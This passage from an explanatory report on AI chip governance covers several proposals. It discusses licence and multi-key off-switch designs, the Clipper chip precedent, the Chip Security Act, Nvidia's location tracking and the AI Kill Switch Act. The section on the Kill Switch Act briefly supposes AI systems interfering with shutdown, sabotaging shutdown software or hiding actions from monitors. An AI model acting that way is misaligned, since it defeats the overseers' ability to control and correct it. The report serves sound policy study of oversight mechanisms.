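A limit that nobody can change avoids these dangers but becomes outdated. Several designs try to reduce one problem without bringing back too much of the other.

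### Licences that expire

If a chip's wiring requires only a current licence, a regulator can change the limit by writing a new one into the next licences issued. If each licence lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly, the new limit reaches half the chips within 15 days and all of them within 30.

Licences short enough to allow fast revision of the limit would also let a keyholder coerce another country, because that country's chips would soon stop if the keyholder refused to renew their licences. Licences that lasted a year would give the country time to negotiate or find other chips. But a regulator who discovered that the limit was too loose would have to wait up to a year for the correction to reach every chip.

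A designer could reduce the harm by letting unlicensed chips keep working in small groups. A hospital could then keep analysing images if its licences stopped, while a cluster of 100,000 chips could not continue a training run. The maximum group size would itself be a permanent limit, though a less important one.

### Approval by several governments

Suppose two governments each hold a signing key. If the chip accepts a licence signed by either, neither government can stop the other's chips, but each can license anything it likes. If the chip needs both signatures, neither can loosen the limit alone, but each can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

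More keyholders allow a compromise in which a change needs signatures from k of n governments. The table gives an example with seven governments, under the assumptions that a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, each government has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a reasonable change, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief obtains enough keys | Chance that refusals block the change |
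|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | one in 10 million |
| 4 of 7 | one in 5,200 | one in 370 |
| 5 of 7 | one in 166,000 | one in 39 |
| 7 of 7 | one in 1.3 billion | about one in two |

Real governments would not act independently. Three allies among the seven could block anything that needed five signatures. If all seven kept their keys in the same model of secure device, one flaw in it could expose every key.

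If governments must jointly sign licence renewals, a blocking group can stop everyone's chips, whereas if their joint signatures are needed only to change the limit, a deadlock leaves the old limit in force. It would therefore be safer to let each country renew the licences for its own chips, up to the joint limit, and require joint approval only to change that limit.

The list of keyholders raises the same dilemma. A designer could put the seven public keys and the required number of signatures in mask ROM, so that no majority of keyholders could vote itself more power. But if a government left the agreement or had its key stolen, that key would remain valid for the life of the chip.

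### Limits that only tighten

Antifuses, which a chip can write once and never erase, could hold a limit that can only be tightened. For example, a chip could start with a limit of 10^21 FLOP per licence and halve it by writing another antifuse each time it receives a signed message. Someone who stole the signing key could not loosen the limit on any chip.

Better algorithms also require a tighter limit. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) over five years. Eight antifuses, each halving the limit, could reduce it by a factor of 256, which would be enough for the working life of the chip.

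A thief could still do great damage by writing all eight antifuses at once, because nobody could reverse the change. With only eight antifuses, however, no message could push the limit below 1/256 of its starting value. The owner could also block a tighter limit by refusing to deliver the message or by cutting off the voltage that writes the antifuses. The regulator would therefore have to withhold new licences until the chip proved that the tighter limit was in place, which would again give the regulator the power to stop chips.

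A more basic objection is that some limits turn out too strict. Ordinary models may come to need more computing power, or defences against a particular danger may improve. Owners would then have chips whose limits could never be relaxed, and regulators who knew this might hesitate to tighten a limit even when they should.

### A new limit in each generation of chips

Regulators could instead leave each chip's limit unchanged after sale and set a new limit for each generation. Such a chip needs no key and accepts no messages about its limit. To keep the limit from being out of date when the chip goes on sale, the factory could write it into antifuses just before shipping and then permanently disable the writing circuit.

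This arrangement is the most like a governor. The buyer knows the limit before paying, and no foreign government can later tighten it or threaten to. The drawback is that a change takes effect slowly, because it applies only to chips sold afterwards. If the total computing power in use keeps doubling every ten months, chips sold before a change still provide 44 per cent of the total after one year (2^(−12/10)) and 19 per cent after two.

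If the new limit were tighter, buyers would also stock up before it took effect, and older chips would rise in resale value. The method works better for a generous limit on group size, which may stay useful for years, than for a cap on total computing set close to the level regulators consider dangerous.

### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt to put government keys into privately owned chips was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. It relied on government-held keys and hardware that was difficult to alter, and its users might have wanted to escape it, though it did not restrict what the phone could do.

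Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government split the key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury. Combining the parts recovered the key, but either part alone revealed nothing about it. Misusing a key would therefore have required people at both agencies, as in a two-of-two signature scheme.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could find a false block that passed the check, and so use the chip's strong encryption without officials being able to read the messages. A false block passes about once in 2^16 (65,536) attempts. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds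 on a related device that Blaze tested, so finding one took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for most phone calls but acceptable for email or stored files.

At the same speed, a 32-bit check would have taken more than five years to defeat. But the check was part of the hardware, so lengthening it would have required new chips. The keyholders' safeguards, which had received most of the public attention, made no difference to this attack.

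The Clipper chip failed commercially as well. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so buyers could not examine it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose calls American officials could decrypt, and people who wanted privacy could use free encryption software. The government had effectively abandoned the chip by 1996.

The comparison with AI chips is imperfect, partly because few companies can make leading AI chips, so buyers would have fewer alternatives than Clipper's did. Abuse of an off-switch would also be easier to discover than abuse of a wiretap, which is meant to be secret, because an owner notices immediately when a chip stops working. The discovery might still come too late to prevent the harm. The precedent is most relevant to exports, because foreign buyers have the same reason to distrust any control to which only the American government holds the key.

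### China's questions about the H20

That distrust appeared before any law required a control. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to comply with American export rules. The regulator published no evidence but cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

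Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. Reber cited the Clipper chip and argued that a hardwired off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He distinguished such a switch from features like remotely wiping a lost phone, which are optional software under the user's control.

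Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch or one that a single stolen key could operate. It is weaker against a limit that has no key to steal. It also does not settle whether buyers should believe the denial. They cannot inspect all of a chip's transistors to confirm that none belongs to a hidden switch. Publishing a control's design would let buyers check the control, but not the rest of the chip.

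Supporters of controls can reply that buyers already depend on the chipmaker, because the chip runs only firmware the chipmaker has signed. But an owner can now decline an update and keep using the chip. A dead man's switch would remove that choice, making buyers much more dependent on the chipmaker.

Another reply is that controls could let more countries buy advanced chips, because exporters would worry less about smuggling. A government that would otherwise get no chips might accept limited ones. This offer becomes less attractive as other suppliers improve, and it appeals least to countries such as China that are trying to build their own chip industries. On balance, the sovereignty objection is strong against licences that one foreign government can withhold, but not against a fixed limit that the buyer knows about in advance.

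### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip controls deals with where chips are rather than how much they compute. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

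The bill also ordered a study of further controls, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department would have had to require any controls it judged appropriate. That could have led to an off-switch, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to the bill on those grounds. Because American and allied customers buy the same chips, an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in military and government systems, or disable them. The risk of disabling comes from the off-switch, since a mechanism that only reports a chip's location need not be able to stop it.

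The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version sponsored by Bill Huizenga by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill. It differs from Cotton's bill in several ways:

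- The Commerce Department would have a year to issue its final rule instead of 180 days.
- Exporters could use on-site audits, written confirmations from a trusted company, or software that exchanges timed signals with a server at a known location. Cotton's bill required location verification on every chip.
- The study of further controls no longer mentions modifying stolen chips.
- The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

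The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This wording does not forbid such features. The department could still order "enhanced" mechanisms after its later assessments, and the text does not explicitly ban a kill switch from being one of them.

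The chip industry objected even to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

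Foster's account is one side's memory of private conversations, but Nvidia's own tracking software makes it plausible. The industry's objection is stronger against a requirement that must work even when the chip's owner is hostile, because an audit or a software signal is easy to arrange only if the owner cooperates.

By December the tracking proposal had support in both chambers. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a text of the bill that included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). These requirements probably came from the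 Chip Security Act, but they were not yet law.

### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate about export controls.

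Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as a tool that let customers monitor their own chips. It already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also reports that, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

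Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an error of 20 miles (32 kilometres) corresponds to 0.32 milliseconds of round-trip time. Ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay. The check can therefore distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in Beijing, but not two buildings across the street from each other.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, which is why the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November. The operator installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out. The tool is most useful when a chip that has been reporting regularly stops, because auditors then know which operator to question.

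The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 statement because it is not a kill switch. But it weakens Reber's distinction between hardware controls and optional, user-controlled software, because the software is no longer optional for these customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as aiming to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

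### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), regulates companies that offer AI systems, whatever chips they use. It covers a company only if all of the following are true:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
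- It offers the system to others, for instance through a website or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that operate or provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so Congress would not need to pass a new law whenever the numbers became outdated. A cost threshold also adjusts partly on its own. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as much, so the threshold in FLOP doubles. This keeps ordinary models outside the rule as computing gets cheaper, but it also lets more capable ones escape it.

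Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Under the bill, these incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor.

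The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* lists the ability to throttle a system among the requirements. The bill's text only requires the department to consider mandating this ability, along with other gradual measures such as switching to an earlier version of the system. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

After a covered incident, the department could order the company to use any of these powers in proportion to the danger. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules give the company some protection against abuse that a chip cannot provide, since a chip has no way to determine whether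 an order is lawful.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the larger fine would cost a fifth of its revenue for as long as it refused to comply. Small violations corrected within 30 days of discovery would not count.

The bill does not require any feature in a chip. A company could comply using only software and staff, though it could also add a power disconnect. If an AI system sabotaged the shutdown software, the department could order the company to shut the system down, but the company would need another way to do so. The order would also do little to stop a thief from running a stolen copy. According to PRIA's legislative tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans.

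### What these measures need from the hardware

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | How it works | Fixed hardware required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June version | tracking requirements in the defence bill, awaiting a vote | audits, written confirmations or timed signals | none |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | announced, with no start date | software that the operator runs | no new hardware |
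| AI Kill Switch Act | in committee | the AI company's own software and staff | none |
| Foster's planned licensing bill | not yet introduced | a licence check before a chip can connect | not yet specified |

Lawmakers have a practical reason to prefer software and inspections, which can cover chips already in use. Software is also easier to correct when a rule proves mistaken. But these measures depend on the operator's cooperation, or at least on an auditor's ability to notice when the operator doesn't cooperate.

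Foster's plan comes closest to the off-switch designs. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Such a bill would have to specify which body issues licences and what happens to a foreign owner if that body refuses to renew their licence.
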